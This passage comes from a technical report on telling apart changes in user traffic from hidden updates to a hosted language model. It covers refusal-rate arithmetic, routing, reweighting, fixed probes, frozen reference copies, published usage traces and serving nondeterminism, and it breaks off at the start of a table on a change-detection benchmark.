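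The loss of users can also hide an update. If users respond to the stricter model by asking half as many medical questions, and nobody tries again after a refusal, the log contains 900 coding prompts and 50 medical ones. The overall refusal rate is then 4.0%, barely above the original 3.8%.

The formula for P_t still holds in these cases, but q_t now depends on earlier responses and therefore on M. Gray's theorems take the distribution of prompts as given, so they do not directly cover this feedback. If the users' habits and the model both stay fixed, the prompts and responses together can still settle into a stationary pattern. After an update, though, users may need weeks to learn what the new version will answer. Khaleghi and Ryabko's allowance for gradual transitions covers this period only if the period is short compared with the segments on either side.

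Feedback also occurs within a conversation, because each prompt includes the model's earlier replies. A conversation that began before an update may put the old version's replies in the new version's prompts. The hospital can partly avoid this problem by recording one value per conversation, such as whether it contained a refusal. This removes the links between turns from the log, but users who change their habits between conversations still affect the log.

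### Routing by content and by load

A service that sends some requests to a different model can still have one fixed response law. If the router chooses model k for prompt x with probability g(k | x), the law is

M(y | x) = Σ_k g(k | x) M_k(y | x)

This is constant as long as the routing rule and the models are. The stream then changes only when the traffic does.

Claude Fable 5 is a disclosed example, since Anthropic said in its launch statement that queries on some topics would receive a response from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) lists certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. If a biology course raised the share of requests redirected to Opus from 5% to 15%, an outsider who looked only at the style of the answers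 might conclude that the provider had replaced the model.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard for requests about building frontier AI systems. If that safeguard depends only on the request, it also leaves the distribution of responses to any given request fixed.

The "request" must include everything the router uses. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the automated checks also examine memory, files and search results, so two identical messages can go to different models. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that has switched stays on Opus until the user switches back, so even the response to a harmless message depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. On the API, customers must set up the switching themselves, so two customers who send the same prompts can get different streams of responses.

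The routing rule can also change. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Redirected biology requests now go to Opus 5, and redirected cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Each revision changes M and can create a genuine changepoint. The apps label each redirected response with the model that wrote it, so an analyst with those labels can distinguish a change in the share of redirected requests from a change in either model.

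Routing by server load is different because the distribution of responses to a request then depends on something outside the request. The load depends on other customers' traffic, which the hospital cannot see. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a busy provider might shorten prompts, send requests to quantized models or sample from a reduced vocabulary, but they do not show that any provider does so. They add that having users in different time zones and routing between data centres may smooth out peaks in load.

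If load follows a regular weekly cycle, the stream's long-run frequencies can still converge, but they no longer match those of one model applied to the average traffic. Suppose the service uses a lighter model by day that refuses 30% of medical prompts, and the usual model, which refuses 20%, at night. With the day and night mixes used earlier, the refusal rates are 10.4% and 3.8%, which average 7.1%. Applying the average medical refusal rate of 25% to the average mix gives only 6.6%. The results differ because medical prompts are most common when the lighter model, which refuses more of them, is in use. A shift in working hours could therefore change the long-run refusal rate without any change in the overall mix of prompts or in the provider's rule.

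### Stratifying and reweighting

An analyst can separate the traffic from the model in four main ways.

| Remedy | What the analyst needs | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stratifying by prompt type | The prompts, and a fixed rule for labelling them | A changing mix within a type |
| Reweighting to a standard mix | The same, with every type present in both periods | Rare types that receive very large weights |
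| Fixed probes | Permission and money to query the service | Server load, and updates that do not affect the probes |
| A frozen reference copy | An identical model to run on the same prompts | Differences between the two serving systems |

Stratifying means splitting the log by type of prompt and examining each part separately. In the hidden-update example, the refusal rate stays at 2% in the coding log but drops from 20% to 8% in the medical log, which makes the update obvious. If the model is memoryless and refuses every medical prompt with the same probability, the medical log is an independent stream regardless of when the prompts arrive, so the analyst could use the stronger methods that require independent samples.

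In practice, the model refuses some prompts within a type more often than others. Suppose half of the medical prompts are about drug doses, which the model refuses 35% of the time, and half are about diet, which it refuses 5% of the time. The medical refusal rate is 20%. If dose prompts grow to 80% of medical prompts, the rate rises to 29% without any update to the model. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer responses in each. The labelling rule must also stay the same, so it cannot rely on a rented model that may itself change.

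Reweighting combines the types again in fixed proportions. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs while the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same, and the standard correction is to weight each observation by

w(x) = q_standard(x) / q_t(x)

The weighted average of r(x) under the current traffic then equals its unweighted average under the standard mix. To compare June with January, the hospital would weight each coding response by 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and each medical response by 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33. June's weighted refusal rate would be 3.8% if the model had not changed. With the more permissive model it is 2.6%, and the difference reveals the update.

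Work on covariate shift usually assumes that the relationship between inputs and outputs has not changed. Here that assumption is the hypothesis under test, so a difference in outputs that remains after reweighting the prompts is evidence against it. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the prompts are described, because reweighting by topic cannot correct for a shift within a topic, such as from health questions about diet to health questions about doses.

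Reweighting also fails for prompt types that are missing from one of the periods, and it wastes data when a type is rare. If only 1% of a month's 10,000 prompts are medical and the standard mix has 30%, each of the 100 medical responses gets a weight of 30. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², then gives about 1,050. Pattern frequencies are harder to correct than the frequencies of single responses. To correct the frequency of pairs, the analyst would have to know how often each pair of prompt types occurs in succession, and longer patterns would require the same information about longer sequences. Reweighting is therefore poorly suited to the distributional distance, which depends on pattern frequencies.

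### Fixed probes

With a fixed probe, the traffic is a single prompt x₀, so P_t(y) is M_t(y | x₀). Tschisgale and Wulff explain that many studies implicitly assume "time invariance", meaning that repeated queries with the same model, settings and prompt are independent draws from one distribution. If this holds between updates, the probe stream meets even the strictest assumptions of changepoint theory.

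Server load can still violate the stationarity condition, and a later section covers the measurements. The outsider can reduce the effect of a regular weekly cycle by sending the same number of probes each week, at random times across the whole week, and comparing the weeks. If the load repeats weekly, every week's set of responses then has the same distribution. Sending a probe every Monday at nine would also avoid the cycle, but it would miss a change that affected only the weekend.

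A single probe provides little evidence about medical refusals. The hospital could instead draw 1,000 prompts from its January log, send them again in June, and compare the new responses with the stored ones. This keeps the traffic fixed while covering the topics the staff ask about. The prompts must be identical, including any date or search result that the software inserts. The comparison cannot detect a change that affects only questions nobody asked in January.

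### A frozen reference copy

The most thorough remedy is to keep a copy of the original model that nobody changes, and to give it the same prompts as the served model as they arrive. Each prompt then produces a pair of responses. If the two models have the same response law and sample independently, then for any prompt x and responses a and b,

Pr(served gives a, reference gives b | x) = M(a | x) M(b | x) = Pr(served gives b, reference gives a | x)

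The two responses are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Since this is true for every prompt, it is also true after averaging over any mix of prompts, whether the traffic follows cycles, trends or no pattern.

To compare refusals, the analyst looks only at prompts that one model refused and the other did not. If the models are the same, each is equally likely to be the one that refused. In the hidden-update example, out of 1,000 June prompts, only the served model would refuse about 33 and only the reference would refuse about 69. If the models were the same, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 attempts. The served model's overall refusal rate is 3.8%, the same as in January.

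This test avoids the impossibility result for stationary ergodic processes because the coin's distribution is known exactly, so the analyst can calculate a threshold for any number of disagreements. It also remains valid when users, who see only the served model's answers, base their next prompt on them, because the next pair is exchangeable whatever they send. The reference must receive the same conversation history as the served model, including the served model's earlier replies. If it held its own conversation, the two models would soon be answering different prompts. The analyst should also fix the number of disagreements in advance, not the number of prompts, because users' reactions can make later disagreements more or less common depending on the outcomes of earlier ones.

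The sequence of disagreements can also help to estimate when an update happened. Before the update, it is a series of fair coin tosses, which is stationary even when the traffic is not. After the update, the tosses are biased, and the bias may vary with the mix of prompts, so the theorems on locating changes do not automatically apply to the post-update part of the sequence.

The main obstacle is obtaining the copy. The hospital can run one if the model's weights are public, but most commercial providers keep theirs private. Otherwise, it could compare a provider's dated snapshot with a model name that the provider may switch to a newer version. That would reveal whether the provider had switched the name, but it could miss a change to serving software that both share, and the hospital would have to trust the provider not to change the snapshot.

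Even with the right weights, a copy on different hardware may round numbers differently, and a busy provider may run its served model differently from the hospital's copy. With enough data, the test will detect these differences too. The hospital could measure the normal gap in January and look for a larger one in June, but the gap also depends on the traffic. Suppose the reference refuses 18% of medical prompts, the served model refuses 20%, and both refuse coding prompts at the same rate. If medical prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall gap triples from 0.2 to 0.6 points, although neither model has changed.

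## Records of what users send to language models over time

How often the hospital would mistake a change in traffic for a change in the model depends on how much real traffic varies. Two kinds of published record help to estimate this variation. Serving traces, which are logs from companies that run models, give the time and length of each request but not its text. Usage studies sort conversations by topic or purpose, which is closer to what determines a refusal, but they usually rely on another model to do this.

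### Bursts and large customers

*JS$^2$* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests, describes two traces that are too short to contain a daily cycle. The Azure trace covers 57 minutes and averages 152 requests a minute, with 632 in the busiest minute. The Qwen-Bailian trace covers two hours and averages 359 requests a minute, with a peak of 488. Wang (2024), in *BurstGPT*, collected 10.31 million requests over 213 days from regional Azure OpenAI services and found that burstiness varied between services and types of model.

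In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a trace of 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on one hosting platform, from April 2025 to April 2026. For most models, the gaps between requests varied more than they would if requests arrived independently at a steady rate, and busy periods tended to persist. When a user sent the same model more than one request, about half of the later requests came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. Most of these must come from software, because people can't type that fast.

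The arrival rate alone does not affect a log with one entry per response, so bursts matter to the hospital mainly when they bring different prompts. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do, based on 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud platform over four months. On one small model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. One of the largest clients sent unusually short prompts, and as it sent more requests overnight, the model's average prompt length fell.

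Over 48 hours, each of the largest clients changed little except in how many requests it sent. The hospital is a single client, so its log may be steadier than the provider's total traffic. But 48 hours is a short period, and the hospital's log mixes departments that are busy at different times.

### Days and weeks

Requests to Alibaba's models peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Xiang and colleagues also compared average prompt and response lengths at three times of day, and found that the highest average was up to 1.63 times the lowest for prompts and up to 1.46 times for responses. On one mid-sized model, prompts were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, but responses were 18% shorter. An outsider who tracked only response length could easily mistake that drop for a model update.

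A worldwide customer base can flatten the daily cycle in request volume. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, studied 1.48 billion requests over four months on a global marketplace and found no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests. Burstiness still varied with the time of day, so traffic can differ between hours even when the request count is flat. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, volume followed a daily and weekly cycle all year, peaking on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time.

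Zhang and colleagues also report "long-term distribution shifts", which were largest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They measured these shifts by comparing requests per second in neighbouring five-minute windows. A stationary stream whose bursts last several minutes would also produce large differences between windows, so this result is weak evidence of drift over months.

Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report, which samples conversations continuously, shows how topics vary by day and hour. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business letters and slide decks made up a smaller share at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice made up a larger one. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep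 advice peaked around 5 a.m.

### Deadlines and school holidays

Some shifts follow the calendar but last only a few days. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on 15 April and dropped sharply the next day. Two such days would have little effect on the overall frequencies in a log of several months, but they might trigger an alarm that checked each day's responses.

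The summer drop in student use is widely known but much less well documented. Fortune (2023) reported an early dip in ChatGPT use and cited the AI researcher François Chollet's explanation that apps for work and school lose activity in summer, although rapid growth hides this in a young app. For 2025, Futurism reported a peak of 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May. Sherwood News (2025) put the June average at 36.7 billion a day, with little recovery in July, and TechRadar (2025) reported 78.3 billion on 18 September.

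All three outlets took their numbers from OpenRouter, the gateway to many providers, so their reports count as one piece of evidence. OpenRouter handles requests sent through an API, not messages typed into the ChatGPT app, and a few large customers could account for much of the fall. Schoolwork is also too small a part of ChatGPT use to explain a drop of more than half. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts tutoring and teaching at 10.2% of messages. Students use ChatGPT for other things too, and the study excludes users who say they are under 18, so the effect of school holidays could be larger than a tenth. Daily requests on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied were highest in late summer and autumn.

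A teaching hospital should therefore expect some seasonal change, but it cannot take the size of that change from the OpenRouter figures.

### Drift over months

Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025. They took one message from each and had gpt-5-mini label it, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, while daily volume grew from 451 million messages to 2.6 billion. The share rose almost as much among the earliest users, so new users were not the main cause.

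The topics of messages also shifted between July 2024 and July 2025. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, and technical help from 12% to about 5%. Searches for information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance, which includes health advice and tutoring, stayed at roughly 29%.

Usage changed faster on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. Average prompts grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% in roughly a year.

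The starting value of the programming figure is less certain than the end value because consistent topic labels began only in May 2025. The figure also counts tokens, and programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If the whole exchange is four times as long, a programming share of half of all tokens corresponds to only a fifth of requests. The share of requests is the relevant one for a log with one entry per response.

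The table compares the speed of these changes with two from Claude, which Anthropic measured in November 2025 and February 2026.

| Service | What changed | From | To | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Messages unrelated to work | 53% | 73% | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | Messages about writing | 36% | 24% | 1.0 |
| Claude | Personal conversations | 35% | 42% | 2.3 |
| Claude | Coursework | 19% | 12% | 2.3 |
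| OpenRouter | Tokens spent on programming | 11% | Over 50% | About 4 |

The population of users changes too. About 80% of ChatGPT's active users had typically masculine first names in its first months, but only 48% did by June 2025. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* describes a later shift towards users aged 35 and over, in data from 111 countries up to June 2026.

Trends from one service do not carry over to another. The average response on OpenRouter grew from about 150 tokens to 400. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median response shrank from a few hundred tokens in spring 2025 to fewer than 100 a year later. The two trends cover different periods, and an average can rise while a median falls, but the hospital still could not use either trend to correct its own log.

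### Who is counted, and who does the labelling

Chatterji and colleagues leave out business, enterprise and education accounts, logged-out users, and anyone who opted out of sharing messages for training. The hospital's staff might fall into several of these groups. OpenRouter labels about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from users who agreed to the analysis in return for a discount. Anthropic's reports cover only Anthropic's products.

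The labels can also be wrong. OpenRouter's classifier, which Google supplies, reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens, while programming prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens. If a coding tool puts the same instructions at the top of every request, the classifier may read only those instructions.

Chatterji and colleagues checked gpt-5-mini's labels against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. They used the same model to label the whole period, so a change of labeller cannot explain their trends. Anthropic has Claude answer questions about each transcript, according to its report on usage in November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). If a company switches to a newer labelling model between two editions of a study, the switch may account for part of the apparent change in traffic.

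### Jumps at launches

Traffic often shifts when a new model or feature appears. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rose sharply around major releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed higher after the first weeks. These users may have switched from other models, so a competitor's launch can change the traffic of an unchanged model.

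A change in price or access can also change what users send to a model. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens that OpenRouter's users sent through xAI's models. In late November the mix broadened to include more technology, roleplay and academic topics. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to xAI offering its model for free through some consumer apps.

The share of ChatGPT requests involving images and other media spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. It then fell, but only to about 7%, compared with 2% the year before. Chatterji and colleagues plot 28-day averages, which are too coarse to show whether the traffic changed on the day of the launch or a week later.

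The Claude figures show how hard it is to separate the two kinds of change afterwards. Anthropic took its November 2025 sample just before it released Opus 4.5, and its February 2026 sample in the week it released Opus 4.6. Between the two samples, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic attributes part of this drop to programmers moving from the chat site to Claude Code, its coding tool. New models, new products and the academic calendar could all have contributed, and it is impossible to tell from two samples how much each did.

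An undisclosed update is easier to isolate than a launch because no announcement attracts new users. It is harder to isolate when the provider announces another change in the same week, for example if it alters an old model's system prompt while releasing a new model. A shift in the hospital's log that week would be poor evidence of an update unless the same shift appeared in responses to unchanged prompts.

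### How long traffic stays steady

For a general-purpose service, these records support treating the mix of prompts as constant for a few hours at most. Comparing whole weeks removes most of the daily and weekly variation, and drift then limits how long the mix can be treated as constant. Suppose the hospital can tolerate a shift of two percentage points in the mix. At the average rates in the table, ChatGPT's move away from work would produce a shift that large in about five weeks, Claude's growth in personal use in less than four, and the change in programming's share on OpenRouter in about two. Launches and deadlines could produce one in a day.

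This is a serious problem for the list estimator in a log of everything users ask, because averaging out the weekly rhythm requires longer segments than the drift allows. The estimator needs 24-week segments to average out four weekly cycles, and over that time the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work would have risen by about nine percentage points. Even over the six-week minimum, it would have risen by more than two percentage points.

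Usage can change even when the number of requests is stable. Nixon and colleagues describe two months in which requests to one DeepSeek model were bursty but "roughly stationary" in number. The tokens processed per hour fell over the same period, so the average exchange must have become shorter.

Prompts to a service with a narrow purpose, such as an advice line that answers only patients' questions, may drift more slowly than prompts to a general-purpose chatbot. The steady share of practical guidance on ChatGPT and the stable habits of Alibaba's large clients suggest this, but none of these records follows the topics of one such narrow customer for months. The hospital would have to label its own prompts to find out how steady their topics are.

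## Repeated identical prompts sent to one model version

Sending the same prompt to one dated version of a model keeps changes in user traffic out of the data stream. Between updates, though, the stream is stationary only if the distribution of the service's responses to that prompt stays the same across hours and days. A few research teams have checked this by repeating the same task for days or months.

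### Three months of one physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. Their paper, *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, is the current version of the study cited earlier. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, describes a battery that can power a bulb for a time t and lists four statements, only one of them correct, about circuits with two batteries and two bulbs. Each response earned 0.25 points for every statement correctly classified as true or false. The temperature stayed at 1 and the system prompt did not change. Data from nine of the 702 time points were lost to a technical fault, leaving 6,930 responses.

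Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time point and fitted a straight line to the averages. They found no significant drift, using standard errors that allow for dependence between averages up to a week apart. A straight line can miss a dip that later reverses, but Chauvin and colleagues also detected no change in the same snapshot's log probabilities when they sent it the prompt "x" from June to December 2025. Their method compares each 24-hour window with the next, so it would not detect a daily cycle.

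Tschisgale and Wulff looked for rhythms using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into sine waves of different frequencies and measures how strongly each contributes, called its power. They used Welch's method, cutting the series into overlapping segments of 175 time points, or about 22 days, and averaging the power across segments. This makes the estimates less noisy but makes neighbouring frequencies harder to tell apart.

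They had predicted which frequencies should stand out. If busy servers give worse answers, and weekdays have a stronger daily rhythm than weekends, then the weekly cycle should change the size of the daily one. With t in days and m for the strength of the weekly effect, the simplest version is

[1 + m cos(2πt/7)] cos(2πt) = cos(2πt) + (m/2) cos(2π(8/7)t) + (m/2) cos(2π(6/7)t)

The first wave on the right has a period of 24 hours. The other two, called sidebands, have periods of 21 and 28 hours.

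Tschisgale and Wulff list six significant frequencies and report that a daily and a weekly rhythm acting together explain them well. They calculate that waves at these frequencies account for 20.3% of the variance in the averages, and that the sum of the waves has a range of 0.139 on the scale from 0 to 1. That range is measured over a long period, in which the waves happen to line up at times, so the swing on an ordinary day would be smaller.

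### Testing the reported rhythm

To test for significance, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the averages 1,000 times, recomputed the power each time, and called a frequency significant if its real power exceeded 95% of the shuffled values at that frequency. They did not correct for the number of frequencies. Segments of 175 points have 87 frequencies above zero, so a series with no rhythm would produce about four significant ones on average. If the frequencies were independent, it would produce six or more about a quarter of the time.

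Shuffling destroys all dependence between answers, not only cycles, so a few weeks of unusually good answers could also push the power at a low frequency over the threshold even if there is no cycle.

The match with the predicted periods is better evidence than the count, but it is weaker the more periods the prediction allows. A daily wave, its two sidebands and a weekly wave account for only four frequencies, so at least two of the six require a more complicated pattern. If the daily and weekly rhythms can have any shape, the prediction includes every multiple of one-seventh of a cycle per day. Those multiples are only about three steps apart on the frequency grid, so almost any peak would be close to one.

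The 20.3% share is also doubtful. A sine wave of amplitude A has variance A²/2, so the six amplitudes in the paper give a total variance of about 0.0007. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so averaging ten of them leaves a variance of 0.26²/10 ≈ 0.0068 from random sampling alone. The rhythm can therefore make up no more than about a tenth of the total variance. The discrepancy may come from scaling, because the paper's illustration of the method sets the power of a wave equal to A², twice its variance.

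Noise alone could produce even a tenth of the variance. In pure noise, each of the 87 frequencies holds about 1.1% of the variance on average, but a frequency needs about 1.8 times that to pass the threshold. Any six frequencies that pass will therefore hold at least 12% together.

A simpler check, without Fourier analysis, would be to compare the variance of the averages with the variance expected from sampling noise, which can be estimated from the spread of the ten responses at each time point. If a rhythm made up 20% of the variance of the averages, that variance would be 25% higher than sampling noise alone would produce. With 693 time points, chance would usually move it by only about 5%. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data, so anyone can make this comparison.

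Because the measurements were taken every three hours, or eight times a day, a cycle that repeated seven times a day would look exactly like a daily one. The study also covers only one question and one model, and Tschisgale and Wulff stress that the cause of the daily rhythm is unknown. They found the best scores at 9 a.m. in Germany, when it is 3 a.m. in New York, and suggest that lighter load might explain this, but they call the reasoning speculative. They propose running the same test on a privately hosted model, where a rhythm caused by shared servers should disappear.

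### Other repeated tests

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, had teams of GPT-4.1 agents search simulated particle-collision data for a hidden signal, and repeated the task over five days that included a weekend. The API responded faster at the weekend, as it would under lighter load, while the average results stayed fairly stable. This is only weak evidence against a weekly cycle in quality, because they generally made 16 runs of each set-up and the results varied widely between runs. In their comparison of models, GPT-4.1's analyses made the signal about 3.4 times as significant on average, with outliers near 10, so the experiment could not have detected a change of a few per cent from day to day.

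Tschisgale and Wulff also cite two studies with longer gaps between sessions. Gupta and colleagues put radiology questions to several hosted models three times, at one-month intervals, and saw measurable changes. In Tschisgale and Wulff's own earlier work, GPT-4o's scores on some physics problems differed significantly between two sessions six weeks apart. Two or three sessions are too few to distinguish a daily cycle from a slow drift or an update.

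### How other people's requests change an answer

Researchers have directly demonstrated one way that server load affects outputs, through batch size and rounding (see the opening section). Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

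The order of addition depends on the batch because a graphics processor divides its work differently for large and small batches. When many requests arrive together, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. When there are only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial results. The same batch gives the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the usual explanation, in which cores finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore wrong for this part of the computation. Results for a repeated prompt can still vary because other users' requests change the batch.

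A rounding difference can grow as a model generates text. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, each 1,000 tokens long. All the responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". Later near-ties between tokens split the responses further, and the most common version appeared only 78 times.

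Such differences affect scores less than wording does. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only the load on a server and found that its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Accuracy can therefore shift by at most 2.5 percentage points, and probably shifts by less, because some wrong answers may become right and offset changes in the other direction.

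Rounding is unlikely to have caused a swing of 0.139 in the GPT-4o scores. Under greedy decoding, a tiny numerical change can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, so that the model picks the other one every time. At temperature 1, which the GPT-4o study used, the same change only slightly alters each token's probability. If the swing is real, it suggests a larger cause, such as the provider using a more heavily compressed model at busy times.

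### The cost of removing the effect

Engineers can prevent this variation with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For example, ordinary software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and leave it whole on a busy one, while a batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With such kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical.

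Using a fixed order is slower than adapting the order to the batch. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses with standard software, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improving one kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in a shared service, one request that requires deterministic output can slow the others. When one request out of eleven required it, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why providers use the technique mainly for debugging and verification.

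Newer methods slow the model much less. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that each stage of the computation has a repeatable shape, which preserves most of the fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, whereas the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, more than doubles it. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels but stop the software from choosing between them according to the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two serving programs.

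Cost is thus a weaker reason than it was a year ago for a provider to leave the variation in place. If providers adopted such a system, a fixed probe at temperature zero would return the same text until something in the service changed, so a single different token would be evidence of a change, though not necessarily to the model. Xin and colleagues tune their settings to each workload, and outputs are guaranteed to match only while those settings stay the same. A provider that retuned its servers for a new pattern of traffic could therefore cause an abrupt changepoint, where previously there was a constant low level of numerical noise.

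### A date hidden in the prompt

A model may receive different input even when a user sends the same text every day, because some services insert the current date into the system prompt, where the user cannot see or remove it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models on standard tests, changing only this date across the whole of 2024. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date, yet accuracy on them differed by 2.5 percentage points on average between a model's best and worst dates. On school mathematics problems, where the models write out their reasoning, the average gap was 7.75 points and the largest was 14.4. The date can change an early word of the reasoning, and that word affects everything after it.

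These gaps overstate the difference between two ordinary days because they compare the best and worst dates of a year, which will be far apart even if most dates are alike. A fairer measure is the standard deviation of accuracy divided by mean accuracy. For one small model on one test, this was 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes from 1 to 128, and 0.48% across three types of graphics processor. Accuracy therefore varied somewhat more across dates than across batch sizes or processors, though three processors are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

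Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a commercial model, from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty, set the temperature to zero and turned off reasoning, but the model still had access to the date. They ran each of three tests twice a day, and the two runs always gave the same score. Accuracy on one test changed by up to 4% between days. Other causes are possible, such as an overnight change in the server's configuration, but the identical scores within each day make the date the most likely one.

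Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no general trend in accuracy by date, with a median correlation of 0.02, but the correlations for individual models and tests ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. If each date had an independent effect, the effects would be easy to average out over several weeks, and a correlation over a full year would seldom be outside ±0.1. Some models therefore seem to have become gradually better or worse on a test as the date in the prompt moved through the year, although nothing else changed. Neighbouring dates share most of their text, so they may have similar effects. If so, the first of a month would be a likely place for a false changepoint.

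The hospital can ask a model for today's date to find out whether the service supplies it. If so, the hospital cannot stop this, but it can check whether a suspected update coincides with a change of date.

### One model name, many configurations

Even a dated snapshot may run on many different server configurations. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in groups of 100 requests between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They used the same account and random seed throughout, with the temperature set to zero, and recorded the system fingerprint, OpenAI's identifier for the server configuration, across 69,600 responses.

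| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |

The two undated aliases had many fingerprints, 137 for gpt-4o and 223 for gpt-4.1, most of which they shared with one of the dated snapshots. The fingerprint must now reflect much more than occasional updates, because OpenAI's guidance suggests that it changes a few times a year. OpenAI has not published the fingerprint's exact meaning, has marked the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

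Different fingerprints do not prove that the answers differed, because two configurations with different identifiers could produce the same text. The totals also combine two situations. The probe stream can be stationary if requests rotate among the same 129 configurations in steady proportions, but not if OpenAI gradually retires old configurations and introduces new ones. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that both happen, but an outsider would need the dates on which each fingerprint appeared to judge how much of each there is. Where the fingerprint field is still available, the hospital could remove some of this variation by comparing responses that have the same fingerprint.

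### Setting a threshold for a fixed probe

Load-dependent rounding has the strongest evidence of the departures from stationarity that can persist under a fixed probe, and it causes the least trouble for locating a change. If load follows a weekly cycle, the long-run frequencies still converge, which is all that Khaleghi and Ryabko's theorems require. The hidden date could cause more trouble, because dates never repeat and their effect seems to build up over months for some models. The quality of GPT-4o's answers may also follow a daily cycle, but this is unproven.

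Even small departures from independence matter when testing whether a change happened at all, because they become detectable in a large enough sample. Suppose the hospital probes with a borderline medical question that the model refuses half the time, and that the date and the load together move the true refusal rate by about one percentage point from day to day. With 1,000 responses a day, sampling noise adds about 1.6 points, so the daily rates vary by about 1.9 points in total. With 100,000 responses a day, sampling noise falls to 0.16 points, but the daily rates still vary by just over one point. Treating those responses as independent draws would then produce a highly significant difference between most pairs of days, even though the provider had updated nothing.

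The hospital should therefore base its threshold on how much results vary between whole days, or preferably whole weeks, during a period when it has good reason to think the model stayed the same. Spreading a fixed number of probes over more days will usually help more than sending more each day.

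## Experiments in which researchers changed the model themselves

Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain whether the GPT-4o snapshot in the last section stayed the same for three months. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by using a model whose weights are public. They can alter a copy by a known amount and test whether a detector distinguishes it from the original. They can also compare the original with itself to count false alarms.

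### Small changes of known strength

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark for testing methods that detect changes in language models. They took five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each, or 290 in all. Within each kind of change, the strength doubles from one copy to the next.

| Kind of change | Weakest | Strongest | Copies per model |
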